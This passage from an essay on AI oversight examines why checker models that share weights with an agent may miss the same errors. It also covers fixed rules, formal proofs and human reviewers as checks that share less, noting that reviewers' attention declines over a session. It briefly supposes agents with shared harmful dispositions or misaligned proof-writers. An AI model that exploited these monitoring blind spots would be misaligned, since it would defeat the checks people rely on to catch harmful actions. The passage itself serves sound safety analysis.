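Finally, harmful actions may be mostly inconsistent, like many of the errors in Hägele and colleagues' experiments. Reducing s from 10% to 1% in the earlier example lowers the floor from 100 harmful actions per million tasks to 10. But those experiments measured mostly ordinary mistakes, and serious harm may have a different balance of bias and variance. Even if only 1% of harmful actions come from a shared disposition, they could cause most of the damage. For extra copies of the checker to help, its misses must be inconsistent too, since every copy can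 miss the same random slip by the agent.

### Checks that share less

Another company's model has different weights but may share errors learned from similar data, so a developer has to test each pair of models for shared errors. A very different checker helps little if it is too weak to understand the action it is checking.

Fixed rules share no weights with any model. A rule that blocks a certain command will block it however the agent justifies running it. Anthropic applies rules first, and its AI checker handles the cases they do not settle. But rules cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw, and Anthropic acknowledges that its list of risky permissions will always be incomplete.

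Formal proof can give much stronger assurance for some software. A developer states a requirement in mathematical form, and a model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A small conventional program then checks every step of the proof and rejects it if it is invalid, even if the model that wrote it is careless or misaligned. The weak point is the requirement. Dung and Mai note that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude some catastrophes. If a copy of the same model writes the requirement, it can also repeat the shared errors there. Many important questions, such as whether an email will mislead its reader, have no precise mathematical statement.

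People bring knowledge that does not come from the model's weights, but their attention declines over a session. In Anthropic's test, they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, they approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may therefore be more useful reviewing a few large decisions than hundreds of small ones. However, users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so the 39% is evidence that they pay attention to plans but does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.
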